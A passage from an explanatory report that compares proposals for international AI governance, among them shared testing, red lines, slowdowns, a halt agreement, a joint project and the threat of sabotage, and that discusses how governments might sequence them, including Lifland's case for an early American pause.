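The table lists the proposals in the order above. The last two do not depend on the United States and China sharing a view of the risk.

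| Proposal | Shared belief it needs | What states promise | Who checks | Who enforces | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests and incident reports | AI accidents could cause serious harm | To test models and exchange information | Each state checks its own companies | Nobody | Can copy the tests |
| Red lines | Certain AI behaviour would be intolerable | Never to allow it | National testers, or a new body | Each state, unless a treaty adds more | Remain free to cross the lines |
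| Amodei's slowdown | Progress is too fast for safety work; for a global version, China agrees | To limit the pace of progress | Evaluators inside companies | Democratic governments at first | China faces chip controls |
| Draft agreement to halt | Superintelligence could cause extinction, and rivals will stop too | To stop AI becoming more capable | Inspectors and rival intelligence agencies | A coalition under the United States and China | Sanctions, then possible sabotage or force |
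| Joint project | A race is too dangerous, but careful builders could succeed | To build advanced AI only together | The project's members | The members | May not build their own |
| Coalition of smaller powers | Strong belief among its members only | To ban dangerous AI and press others to do so | The members | The members, through trade | Economic pressure to join |
| Threatened sabotage | None, but each fears a rival's success | Nothing | Spies | Each state, by attacking | Any state may be a target |

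Governments could combine several of these, and some proposals depend on it. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then add restrictions as political support grew. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and extending it abroad. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

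Small first steps have a drawback if governments treat them as enough. An incident channel does not delay superintelligence, and the drafters warn that a halt becomes harder to verify the longer governments wait, as chips spread and training requires fewer of them.

Lifland would therefore start with the hardest step, a pause in American AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. An American president would have to accept a pause before knowing whether China would follow, though the plan doesn't depend on China believing the warning before the pause begins.
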